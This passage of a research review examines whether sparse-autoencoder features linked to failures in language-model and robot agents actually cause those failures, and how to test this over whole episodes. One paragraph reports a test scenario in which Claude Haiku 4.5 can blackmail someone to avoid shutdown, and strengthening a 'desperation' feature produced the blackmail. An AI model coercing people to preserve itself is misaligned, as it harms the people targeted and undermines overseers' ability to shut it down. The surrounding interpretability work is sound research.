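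A feature that responds to "wait" might still change what the model writes next, and only the steering experiment tests that. Steering produced minimal changes on the benchmarks, but the experiment was small. The classification also favored the explanation that features respond to particular words, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting words and counted the strongest result for each feature.

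### Clean separation with weak steering

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can do interpretability research, provides a larger comparison of separation and steering. Ten agents searched SAEs for Gemma 2 9B to find the feature that best represented each of 20 concepts, including the Portuguese language, cats and tax filing. Each SAE had 131,072 features. The agents wrote their own test sentences, saw which features fired, and submitted one feature per concept. They could not test steering before submitting.

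The benchmark then measured how well each feature separated text about the concept from other text, including deliberately confusing examples such as English sentences about Portuguese. It also steered Gemma with each feature, and GPT-4o rated how strongly the concept appeared in the output. The steering score counts only improvement over both ordinary output and output steered in a random direction.

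| | Best agent | Expert-chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Separation (0 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering (0 is no improvement, 100 is the maximum) | 31.47 | 57.75 |

The best separation score, from Moonshot's Kimi K3, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96. The best steering score, from xAI's Grok 4.6, corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3 points on GPT-4o's four-point scale. Even the expert-chosen features, which separated the texts almost perfectly, improved the rating by only about 2.3 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that finding a selective feature does not readily lead to finding one that steers well.

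The gap between agents and experts is weaker evidence. Some of the expert features came from a public list of features already in use for steering, so people had probably chosen them partly for their effects. The averages also hide that, for Portuguese, good separation was a useful sign that a feature would steer. Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored at least 85 for steering. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that fired more strongly on one of the model's own English test sentences than on the Portuguese one, and that feature scored zero for steering.

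This benchmark tested only whether steering could add a concept to the output, so the low scores don't show whether any of these features is necessary for its concept.

### A toy model with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by building a tiny network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers. The network kept 22 of the features and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs on the eight numbers and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones.

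Bal then presented each true feature alone and checked whether its match fired. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never fired, so ablating them changed nothing. In the best SAE, 2 of 22 never fired. Most of the 17 must have been poor matches to begin with, because only about 11% of features passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90 in SAEs with the same settings as the poor one. The abstract nevertheless describes the 17 as having passed it. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the computation, 18 features passed the threshold in the poor SAE, and only 3 of their matches never fired. In the best SAE, 2 of 22 again never fired. The figure of 17 therefore comes from one poor SAE and is not an estimate of how often well-matched features do nothing.

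The two silent matches in the best SAE had almost perfect directions. The network had stored some pairs of features on one line, pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each line. Since an SAE activation can't be negative, that feature fired for only one member of the pair, and ablating it had no effect on the other. But pushing the activations the opposite way along the line did produce the other member. In one case, the effect was 310 times larger than the average effect on the other outputs. A feature can therefore fail an ablation test even though its direction has a strong and specific effect.

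The toy model also provides evidence in favour of association scores, because features with higher cosine similarity tended to have more specific effects when ablated, particularly when the SAE was good. Across both original SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of how specifically ablation affected the intended feature was 0.657. After retraining, it was 0.859 for the best SAE and 0.471 for the poor one, counting only features that fired.

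These correlations measure how well a feature matches a known true direction, not how strongly it is associated with failure. A search for failure-mode features also selects features because they fire, so it would rarely return one that never does. Bal's small check on GPT-2 small is closer to practice. Of 83 hand-written concepts, only 7 had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those 7 matches never fired. For the typical match, ablation changed the concept's own words about 1.6 times as much as words for the other concepts. With so few features, the true ratio could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 5.

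### Looking at what a feature feeds into

A feature's effect depends on what later layers do with it. In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) use features' connections to later layers to predict which ones will steer the model. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns how features in one layer contribute to later layers.

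Two of these features fire on the word "green". They fire most strongly on similar examples and directly promote similar words. Both are active when the model answers what colour grass is, but suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves it unchanged. The ineffective feature connects mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. Whether suppressing a feature changes the answer can depend on the question, even when the feature fires on the same word.

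To test this more widely, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
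|---|---|
| Strongest activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating examples, Claude did barely better than chance, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen features that looked alike. Adding the downstream features helped modestly. In a group of five, the right feature's average rank was about 2.4 at best, compared with 3 for guessing. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only ten groups and no error bars, and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary work.

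They also tried the method on features related to desperation, using a test scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. One candidate feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Only that feature made the model blackmail someone when strengthened.

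## What has been found in real agents?

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would switch off a failure-mode feature in a running language-model agent, let each episode finish and count how many more succeed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that researchers studying agent failures mostly sort them into categories and rarely look inside the model for a cause. AgentBench, a set of test tasks for agents, uses labels such as "Invalid Action", which describe what the agent did but not why. In robotics, one team came closest to a direct test by retraining robot models to weaken features linked to failure, but there seems to be nothing close for agents that work with text, web pages or tools. Other studies have intervened on single actions, blocked a behaviour instead of a feature, or ablated features with no known link to failure.

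### A web agent that names missing page elements

In the most detailed study of a text agent, Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, a program listed the actions available on the page, and the model was prompted to choose one. The model wrote a one-sentence thought and then an action with a selector, the code that identifies an element on the page. An action counted as hallucinated if it was not on the list. With at most ten steps per task, the 300 episodes contained 2,071 actions, 32.6% of them hallucinated.

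In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". The model usually went wrong in this way, settling on a generic plan, such as searching, and naming whatever button or box the plan needed. Aghzal and colleagues saw this by converting each layer's activations into the words they favoured. In the later layers of hallucinated cases, the leading words were "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24 the leading word was often the Chinese word for "search", which gave way to the English one in later layers.

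They then trained probes to separate hallucinated actions from valid ones and tested them on episodes the probes had not seen. A probe that read layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80. They take this as a sign that the model has already committed to the mistake. But the probe may instead detect pages where the mistake is likely, such as a page without a search box, and it would then predict well even if the model chose its action later. Probes that read the start of the selector did better, but by that point the model had written its thought and usually the type of action, and either could reveal the mistake.

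To test whether the probe's direction affects the action, they steered along it towards the "valid" side. Each cell below gives the fix rate, then the break rate, in percent.

| Where they steered | Strength 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 14.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 1.5 | 41.5 / 10.8 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 0 / 100 |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 43.9 / 0 | 75.6 / 3.1 | 85.4 / 7.0 | 48.8 / 30.2 | 0 / 96.9 |
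| Start of the selector's value, layer 18 | 14.6 / 4.6 | 46.3 / 10.1 | 46.3 / 19.4 | 12.2 / 57.4 | 0 / 100 |

The best steering setting fixed 85.4% of hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of valid ones. If those rates held for all the agent's actions, hallucinations would fall from 32.6% of actions to about 9.5%. The percentages are consistent with a test in which steering fixed 35 of about 41 hallucinated actions, so the true fix rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The 85.4% figure is also probably somewhat high, because it is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the probe had predicted hallucinations in advance, fixed at most 41.5%.

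Aghzal and colleagues don't report a control that steers in a random direction. But general damage to the model is a less likely explanation here than in the experiments on looping text, because a valid action has to match an entry on the list, and an edit that only disrupted the model would rarely produce a match.

The direction depended partly on how the prompt was laid out. The original prompt gave the action list in JSON, a format for structured data. When the researchers switched to a numbered list and reran the same 300 tasks, the probes became much less accurate. Steering at the best position and strength fixed 58.1% of hallucinated actions, with the same break rate of 7.0%. The fix rate was also 25 to 34 percentage points lower at the two weaker strengths. Since steering still fixed more than half of the cases, the direction must encode something besides the format, but a developer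 who changed the prompt would need to test it again.

### Why the cause was hard to locate

Steering at one position could change the action, but this didn't show which parts of the model had produced the mistake. Aghzal and colleagues looked for those parts among the attention heads and the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. They tried more than 40 combinations of strengthening some components and weakening others. In the best one, they tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. This fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones, which would lower the overall share of hallucinated actions by only about one percentage point.

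Changing single components could make valid actions invalid, but the results didn't resemble the agent's own mistakes. When the agent hallucinated naturally, it produced plausible labels such as "Search make, model, or keyword", whereas multiplying one feed-forward layer's output by ten produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000". An induction test that counted only invalid actions would have wrongly recorded these strings as a success.

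These results are compatible with the strong effect of steering. The residual stream is a sum, so many components can each contribute a little to the same direction. Steering changes the total directly, whereas editing a few components leaves most of the contributions in place.

The part of the prompt responsible was no easier to identify. The researchers took steps where the model had chosen a valid action and replaced its representation of the action list with random noise. In about half of those steps, the agent had already used the same selector earlier in the episode, so it could copy the selector from its history when the list was unreadable. Because both the list and the history contained the selector, damaging only one of them could make that source look unimportant.

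They also tried to build matched pairs of runs so that they could copy activations from a valid run into a hallucinated one. Naturally occurring valid and hallucinated actions came from different pages, tasks and histories, so the researchers took valid actions, deleted the chosen entry from the list and ran the model again. Only 38% of these reruns produced a hallucination, because the model often found another valid action.

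The paired runs then diverged. One step later, they chose the same action in 28.1% of pairs, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical words. Activations from later steps were therefore no longer comparable. Researchers could still compare activations at the step where the deletion happened, because the two prompts there differ by one entry, but only for the minority of cases in which the deletion caused a hallucination.

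The SAE results are the weakest part of the study. A search through the SAE's 131,072 features found mostly features that promote words unrelated to the mistake. Aghzal and colleagues do not report ablating any of them, so their effect on the agent's actions is unknown.

The search also used layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers, while steering worked best at layers 17 and 18. Almost nothing follows layer 27 except the conversion to word scores, so a feature there can do little besides promote or suppress particular words. The search could easily have missed an earlier feature that shaped the agent's plan. The paper is inconsistent about which tokens it examined, giving the action list in one place and the start of the selector's value in another.

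### From valid actions to successful episodes

The web-agent study shows that an edit inside a model can repair one well-defined kind of bad action. It did not measure whether steering helped the agent complete more tasks, and steering might not help. A "fixed" action appears on the list but isn't necessarily useful, since an agent could click the wrong link at every step without hallucinating any actions. A hallucinated action may also do little harm if the agent recovers at the next step.

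Small break rates add up over an episode. If steering has an independent 7% chance of breaking each valid action, an episode of ten valid actions has a 52% chance of containing at least one broken action. A developer could limit this by steering only when a probe predicts a mistake, but the probe will sometimes be wrong.

An experiment on repeated tool calls shows that an agent's behaviour can change without a corresponding change in its success. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines what small models do after a tool call fails. The program that runs an agent usually adds the failed call and its error message to the transcript so that the model can learn from them. In six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this record made the models more likely to repeat the failed call. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the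 failure to 0.54 afterwards.

Gumaan separated the effect of the call's text from that of the error message by inserting a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded". Write $C$ for the transcript before the attempt, $a$ for the failed call, $o$ for the error message and $n$ for the neutral reply. The total change in the call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, n) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{effect of the call's text}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, n)}_{\text{effect of the error message}} .$$

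For Qwen2.5-0.5B on simulated office tasks, the text of the failed action contributed 9.91 to the increase in repetition and the error message contributed 4.00. The error message may have encouraged repetition by naming the tool and the faulty argument again. When models had to repair programs, the error message slightly discouraged repetition, but seeing the failed program encouraged it far more. Overall, the text of the failed action accounted for 83% of the increase.

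Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The model always generated the most likely token. The table compares the standard transcript with five changes to it or to how the model generates text. "Repeats" is the share of failed calls that were identical to an earlier failed call in the same episode.

| Version | Tasks solved | Repeats | Episodes ending in a loop |
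|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Failed call replaced by a short description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Ban on repeating failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

During text generation, the ban blocked the last token of any string that had already failed, which forced the model to write something else. Repeats fell from 31% to 8%, but the agent still solved the same ten tasks and failed the same fourteen. With so few failures, the true share of failures it fixes could still be as high as about 19%.

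The instruction had the opposite pattern. It raised the success rate by 17 percentage points but didn't clearly reduce repeats (the confidence interval for the reduction included zero). Gumaan doesn't claim to know why it helped. Deleting the failed attempt increased repeats because it restored the exact transcript that had produced the bad call, and a model that always outputs its most likely token will then write the same call again.

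Repetition was common in this agent's failures, but preventing most of it didn't turn any failed episode into a success. This was partly because the model had other problems, such as writing ordinary prose in 18% of its actions where the program expected a tool call. A stronger agent might make better use of the steps saved by banning repetition, and results from one very small model aren't enough to draw a conclusion about agents in general.

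The ban prevented the model from writing certain strings but didn't suppress any feature, so the model's internal activity could still favour them. Suppressing a feature that only promotes repeated calls should help this agent no more than the ban did, but suppressing one that also leads the model to choose poor alternatives could help more. Gumaan's experiment can't distinguish these cases because it didn't examine any features.

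### A robot that stops beside the pot

Robot simulators make it easier to connect features with whole episodes, because researchers can save the state of the world and restart from it. OpenVLA, the model that Rogers and colleagues studied, is a language model adapted into an agent that controls a robot arm. At each step it produces seven tokens, each picking one of 256 settings for part of the movement. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the model runs again. Unlike most text agents, OpenVLA has no record of earlier steps.

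Feature 480 is the closest published example of an SAE feature that marks failure in a real agent. Of the 30 episodes in which it was strongest, 29 ended in failure. Rogers and colleagues watched the recordings and found that its activation rose sharply and stayed high while the arm was almost still near the object it was supposed to pick up. In the task with two moka pots, the gripper reached the middle pot and kept touching it but never carried it to the stove.

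Strong firing of the feature was a much better sign of failure than firing at any strength. The feature fired in 303 of the 500 episodes, but only 242 episodes failed, so it must have fired in at least 61 successful ones. Its meaning also varied between tasks. In a task with a mug and a microwave, an automatic description linked it to moving the mug towards the open door, an ordinary step in that task.

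Rogers and colleagues' scoring method favours features that respond to being stuck. Every failed episode ran to the 520-step limit, so it had more chances to produce a high 40-step average than a success that ended early. When the arm stalls, the model also keeps receiving nearly the same image. Since they measured the feature at layer 0, averaged over the image tokens, it probably reflects the camera image more than any decision by the model. Suppressing it might remove information about the scene without getting the arm to move.

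Differences between tasks are an even bigger problem for three other failure features, numbers 850, 35 and 467. Each also had 29 failures among its top 30 episodes, but all 30 came from the task with two moka pots, where the robot failed 44 times out of 50. Picking 30 of those 50 episodes at random would give at least 29 failures about 3% of the time. If 100 of the SAE's 2,048 features responded mainly to the scene with the pots, about three would reach this score by chance.

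### Measuring the point of no return

A feature that rises when the arm stalls might still appear early enough to matter. To check whether a warning comes in time, Rogers and colleagues used the point-of-no-return estimate introduced earlier. From each saved state of the simulator, they let OpenVLA continue four times, with whatever remained of the 520 steps. The estimated chance of recovery at step $t$ was the share of these continuations that succeeded:

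$$\hat{R}_t = \frac{\text{successful continuations from step } t}{4} .$$

OpenVLA originally chose its most likely action at every step, so restarting it the same way would only have reproduced the failure. The researchers therefore sampled from its possible actions in the continuations. They tested 838 saved states from 51 failed episodes. With four continuations per state, the estimated success rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so their 10% threshold requires every continuation from the point of no return onwards to fail.

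Four failures in a row are weak evidence about any single state, because they would happen about a third of the time if the true chance of recovery were 25%. Several such states in succession are more convincing. Rogers and colleagues describe two further problems:

- **The step limit.** With fewer than 100 steps left, only 0.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 18% to 23% when 200 steps remained. A late state could therefore look hopeless just because time was short. They excluded points of no return after step 420 from their main comparison, which left 25 failures.
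- **The sampling.** In one episode, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, and random variation sometimes shook it loose. When the arm was carrying something, the same variation made it drop the object more often. The estimate could therefore be too high in some states and too low in others.

A predictor that used all the SAE features distinguished failures from successes before the point of no return with an AUC of 0.71 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79), so the features together give some warning while the robot can still recover. But 83% of the sudden jumps in the predicted chance of failure came after the estimated chance of recovery had already fallen to 10% or below. The researchers don't report when feature 480 rises relative to this point, so it could be an early contributor or a late symptom.

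The researchers did not suppress feature 480 or any other feature. They suggest that what happens as feature 480 rises might help explain the failures, but they also say that such features are better understood as markers of the outcome than as causes, which is the right reading of the published evidence.

### Robot features that do change behaviour

Other experiments show that changing a single feature can alter what a robot does over a whole episode. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), cited by Rogers and colleagues, found features for particular motions and showed that some of them steer the robot's behaviour. "VLA" stands for vision-language-action, the family of models that includes OpenVLA.

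Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of ablations in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They looked for features connected to events in a task instead of comparing failures with successes. A program marked key moments in the path of the robot's arm, such as reaching an object or letting it go, and grouped similar moments. The researchers then ranked features by how sharply their activation changed at those moments. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activation over the task and drew some at random.

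They set one feature at a time to zero, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error, and let the robot attempt its tasks. Besides OpenVLA, they tested π0.5, a robot model with one part that reads images and instructions and another that produces movements. The table gives the share of episodes that succeeded, averaged over the features in each group.

| | No ablation | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
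|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, reading part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, movement part, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

Ablating an event feature in OpenVLA reduced the robot's successes by more than a quarter on average. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain this drop, because ablating the most active features did much less harm even though they contribute more to the activations over an episode. The random features are a weaker control than the most active ones because they only had to fire in one episode to be included, so many may have been inactive most of the time.

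In π0.5, the effect of intervening on features depended on which part of the model was changed. In the part that processes images, no group of features had much effect, and Jin and colleagues suggest that changing behaviour there may require editing several features together. In the part that produces movements, ablating almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail nearly every time. They interpret this as general sensitivity to ablation, which reveals little about what any one feature does. In OpenVLA, ablating features chosen for one task's events harmed other tasks about as much, so those features weren't specific either.

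Keeping the reconstruction error was essential. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 0 with the SAE's reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68.0% to zero, even though the SAE accounted for 91% of the variance. Small errors led the model to choose slightly different movements, and the robot usually stopped. If researchers removed a feature like number 480 from the reconstruction and passed on the result without adding the error back, they could cause the stalling they were trying to fix.

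Strengthening a feature sometimes changed how the robot did a task without changing whether it succeeded. On two bowl-placing tasks, multiplying one feature per task in π0.5 by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl about 6 or 7 centimetres higher, and all 50 attempts succeeded. One of the two features came from the random group. Comparing failed and successful episodes would give no reason to pick out either feature, although both clearly affected behaviour.

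These experiments show that researchers can ablate features over whole episodes and measure the result. But the experiments mostly identify features that the robot needs to succeed. Jin and colleagues didn't select features by whether they fired during failures, and no feature group in the table raised the success rate by more than a fraction of a point when ablated.

### Retraining a robot against its failure features

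*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* comes closest to testing whether lowering failure-mode features makes an agent succeed more often. It concerns a mistake in which the robot acts as if something had happened that hadn't. For example, the gripper closes on empty air, but the arm still moves to the destination and the gripper opens as if to release an object.

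The researchers sorted episodes into successes without such a mistake, failures with one and failures without one. For each feature, they took the highest activation in every episode and averaged it within each group. The feature's score was

$$s = \bar m_{\text{failed, with mistake}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar m_{\text{succeeded}} + \bar m_{\text{failed, without mistake}}\right) .$$

The score compares the mistaken failures with other failures, which are also likely to be long, so episode length should distort it less than it distorts a simple comparison of failures with successes. The researchers combined this score with two related ones and chose the top five candidates, each a feature measured over one region of the image, such as the gripper. They also chose five features linked to success.

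They trained a small set of added weights to weaken the failure features on data from mistaken failures and strengthen the success features on data from successes, a method they call SOUL. They did not ablate these features while the robot was running. Both robots improved in simulation.

| | Episodes with the mistake | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, before | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| OpenVLA, after | 44.0% | 58.0% |
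| π0.5, before | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| π0.5, after | 22.9% | 54.3% |

SOUL turned 40% of the originally failed episodes into successes. It also preserved an average of 89% of what had gone right before, counting both successful episodes and individual steps without the mistake.

Most of the improvement came from lowering the failure features. Averaged over the two robots, the success rate was 34.0% before training, 55.2% after training that only lowered the failure features, and 56.2% after the full method, which also strengthened success features.

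This is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't show that the features caused the failures. Training can lower a feature's activation while improving the robot for other reasons. For instance, if the robot learned to look more carefully at the gripper, it would miss fewer objects, and the failure features would fire less often as a result. An ablation avoids this problem because it changes the feature directly without changing the weights.

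The study's comparisons only partly show how much of the gain depends on choosing failure features. An alternative method, which trained the robots to avoid the actions they had taken in mistaken failures, reduced success to zero for OpenVLA and 4.8% for π0.5, so training on failed episodes does not automatically help. Choosing features from the whole image instead of from particular regions raised average success only to 42.7%, which suggests that the choice of features matters. But all of these versions used features associated with the mistake. The study doesn't report a comparison with training against five equally active features that lack this association.

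## How should a feature be tested over a whole episode?

To test a feature over a whole episode, researchers need to suppress it while an agent runs, let the agent finish, and compare its success rate with that of unedited runs from the same starting point. One run per prompt was enough for GPT-2 small because it produced its answer right after the edit. An agent may take dozens of actions between the edit and the outcome, and each action changes its next input.

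### What changes over many steps

Changing one action changes the next observation, which changes the next action. The altered and original runs soon have little in common, as Aghzal and colleagues found when they tried to build matched pairs for their web agent. Researchers can then no longer compare the runs step by step and have to compare their outcomes, which also depend on many later random choices unrelated to the feature.

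Text the agent has already written can still carry the information that a suppressed feature held. Suppose a feature leads a coding agent to write "the tests are unreliable, so I'll ignore them" at step 12. If researchers suppress the feature from step 13 onwards, the sentence is still in the transcript, and the agent may go on ignoring the tests because it keeps reading it. A transcript can strongly affect what an agent does. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment with repeated cooperation games in which researchers replaced most of a model's 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds. The model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, although weaker models changed less.

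An agent's earlier actions also affect the environment. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct repository, but only 36.5% when they inherited the repository as earlier work had left it. Deleting the sentence about unreliable tests would not restore any files the agent had damaged because of it. The agent would then have a clean history but damaged files, a combination it would never meet in practice. It is safer to go back to a point before the feature had any influence.

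An edit can also come too late. If a feature led the agent to delete the only copy of a file at step 12, suppressing it at step 20 can't rescue the episode, even though the feature caused the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often robots reach states they can't recover from by restarting them from saved points in a simulator. Of 66 failures by a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, only 14 contained a saved point from which the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it carried on.

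The number rose to 34 when the researchers also tried a scripted manoeuvre that backed the arm away before the robot resumed. So whether an episode can still be rescued depends partly on the method of rescue. Suppressing the feature may let the agent recover from a state where the unedited agent always fails.

### The test, step by step

Nobody appears to have run the following test on a failure-mode feature, but each part has a precedent in work on agents or robots.

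1. Choose the feature on one set of tasks and test it on another. Splitting by episode isn't enough, because a feature that only recognises a word in one task would still look good on new episodes of that task.
2. Write down the smallest fix rate that would count as a success, the largest acceptable break rate and how long the edit will last.
3. Run the agent on the new tasks without any edit, saving the environment, the transcript and the state of the random number generator at every step. Keep the failed and successful episodes in which the feature fired.
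4. Go back to the last saved state before the feature first fired.
5. Continue from that state in three ways: with no edit, with the feature suppressed, and with an equal-sized edit to a random feature that is active about as often.
6. Run several continuations of each branch to the end, with fresh random choices.
7. Compare success rates across the branches, separately for the episodes that originally failed and those that originally succeeded.

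If the episode is rerun from a point before the feature first fires, the transcript up to that point contains nothing the agent wrote under the feature's influence. For a dense feature, that point is the start of the episode. The feature should normally stay suppressed until the end, because a feature suppressed for only one step may fire again at the next.

The table below shows invented results for 40 failed and 40 successful episodes, with five continuations of each in every branch.

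| | No edit | Feature suppressed | Random feature edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes: continuations that succeed | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Successful episodes: continuations that fail | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |

The raw fix rate is 30%, but a third of those episodes would have succeeded without the edit. Suppression therefore adds 20 percentage points, while the random edit adds only 2, so general disruption explains little of the effect. Suppression also turns successes into failures 5 percentage points more often than no edit does. If the agent fails half of the episodes in which the feature fires, suppression raises its success rate on them from 50% to 57.5%.

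The unedited column is also a check on the method. If researchers choose the restart point without looking at how the episode ended, as they do here, chance rescues and chance breakages should cancel out on average, so the agent's overall success rate should not change. A large imbalance would suggest that restoring the state itself changed the run.

Another useful branch has a person or a stronger model replace the agent's action with a better one. If the better action rescues the episode and suppression doesn't, the episode was still recoverable, so the edit didn't come too late. If nothing rescues it, the episode provides little evidence about the feature.

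### Checking the restored state

The branches are comparable only if each starts from the intended state. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) rebuilds a state by repeating every recorded action in its simulator, and continues only if every observation matches the original exactly. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, then lets the agent continue from the recorded transcript up to that step instead of repeating the earlier steps, so both versions have the same past.

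Saved data may lack something needed to reproduce the original run, even if it is copied perfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

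The saved data had left out the position of the random number generator, so all five copies drew the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Saving that position removed every difference from the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking only the final result, which was the same in all 24 states. A researcher therefore needs to compare at least some restored runs with the original, step by step, before making any edits.

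That comparison uses the original random sequence, but the continuations that measure success need new ones.

### Why the unedited branch is needed

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt just because it makes different random choices. *ReplayRCA* shows how often this can happen. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failed runs by small agents issuing refunds and processing product recalls in a simulated retailer's back office. They asked 13 models to find the decisive mistake in each run and replace it with one better action. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its own.

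When the agent's own action was replayed at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without an unedited branch for comparison, an edit that did nothing would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures. The best diagnoser, Grok 4.7, reached a success rate of 55.8%, which was 51.3 percentage points higher than that of the original action at the same steps.

Those two figures imply that replaying the original action at the steps Grok chose succeeded only about 4.5% of the time. These replays probably repeated the decisive mistake, whereas restarting from an earlier step gives the agent another chance to avoid it. Because the chance of recovery depends heavily on where a run restarts, the unedited branch has to start from the same state as the edited one. Runs restarted from before the feature first fired may recover fairly often.

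Other studies give lower rates. Canale and Soulis cite one in which reruns without guidance repaired 6.9% of failures. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed data from 22 models that attempted 108 tasks three times each. The counts imply that when one run failed, another run by the same model on the same task succeeded about 10% of the time.

Chance recovery can also make a harmless early step look important. When *Causal Agent Replay* redraws a step, it also redraws every later one, which gives the agent another chance at the step that mattered. The paper therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance. Researchers could adapt this to features by starting suppression at successively later firings and finding the last one at which it still gives better outcomes than no edit. So far, the paper has validated its rule only on artificial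 models with known causes.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the chance of recovery is 10% and researchers want to detect a feature whose suppression raises it to 30%. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Writing $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the two success rates and $\bar p$ for their average, the number of runs needed in each branch is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 62 .$$

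The number changes quickly with the size of the effect, and more slowly with the chance of recovery.

| Success without the edit | Success with the edit | Independent runs per branch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 28% | 48% | 92 |

These figures hold only if every run is independent, and continuations of the same episode are not. Suppose researchers run five continuations per episode in each branch. If suppression raises every episode's chance of success from 10% to 30%, about 12 episodes are enough, or 60 runs per branch. But suppression might make two episodes in nine succeed every time and have no effect on the rest. The average success rate would still be 30%, but researchers would need about 34 episodes, or 170 runs per branch. Extra continuations make each episode's result more precise, but they don't show how often other episodes would respond.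 Episodes from the same task raise a similar problem, so adding tasks is better than rerunning a few.

Testing 34 failed and 34 successful episodes, with three branches per episode and five continuations of each branch, takes 1,020 runs. Canale and Soulis estimate that separating two diagnosers 10 points apart would take about 84 failed runs, more than the 62 they had. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues needed fewer runs because they started with four continuations from each saved state and increased the number to 16 only where the result was near their threshold. They also used a cautious estimate, under which two successes in four did not count as a 50% chance.

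If none of 30 independent runs is rescued, the true rescue rate could still be as high as about 10%. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no rescues is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 9.5%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 runs without a rescue. The runs also need to come from different episodes, since 30 continuations of one episode would show only that this episode is hard to rescue.

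How we should read such a result depends on how often the unedited branch recovers. If it recovers 10% of the time, we would expect three recoveries in 30 runs with an edit that does nothing, and would see none only 4% of the time. Seeing none would then be weak evidence that the edit makes things worse.

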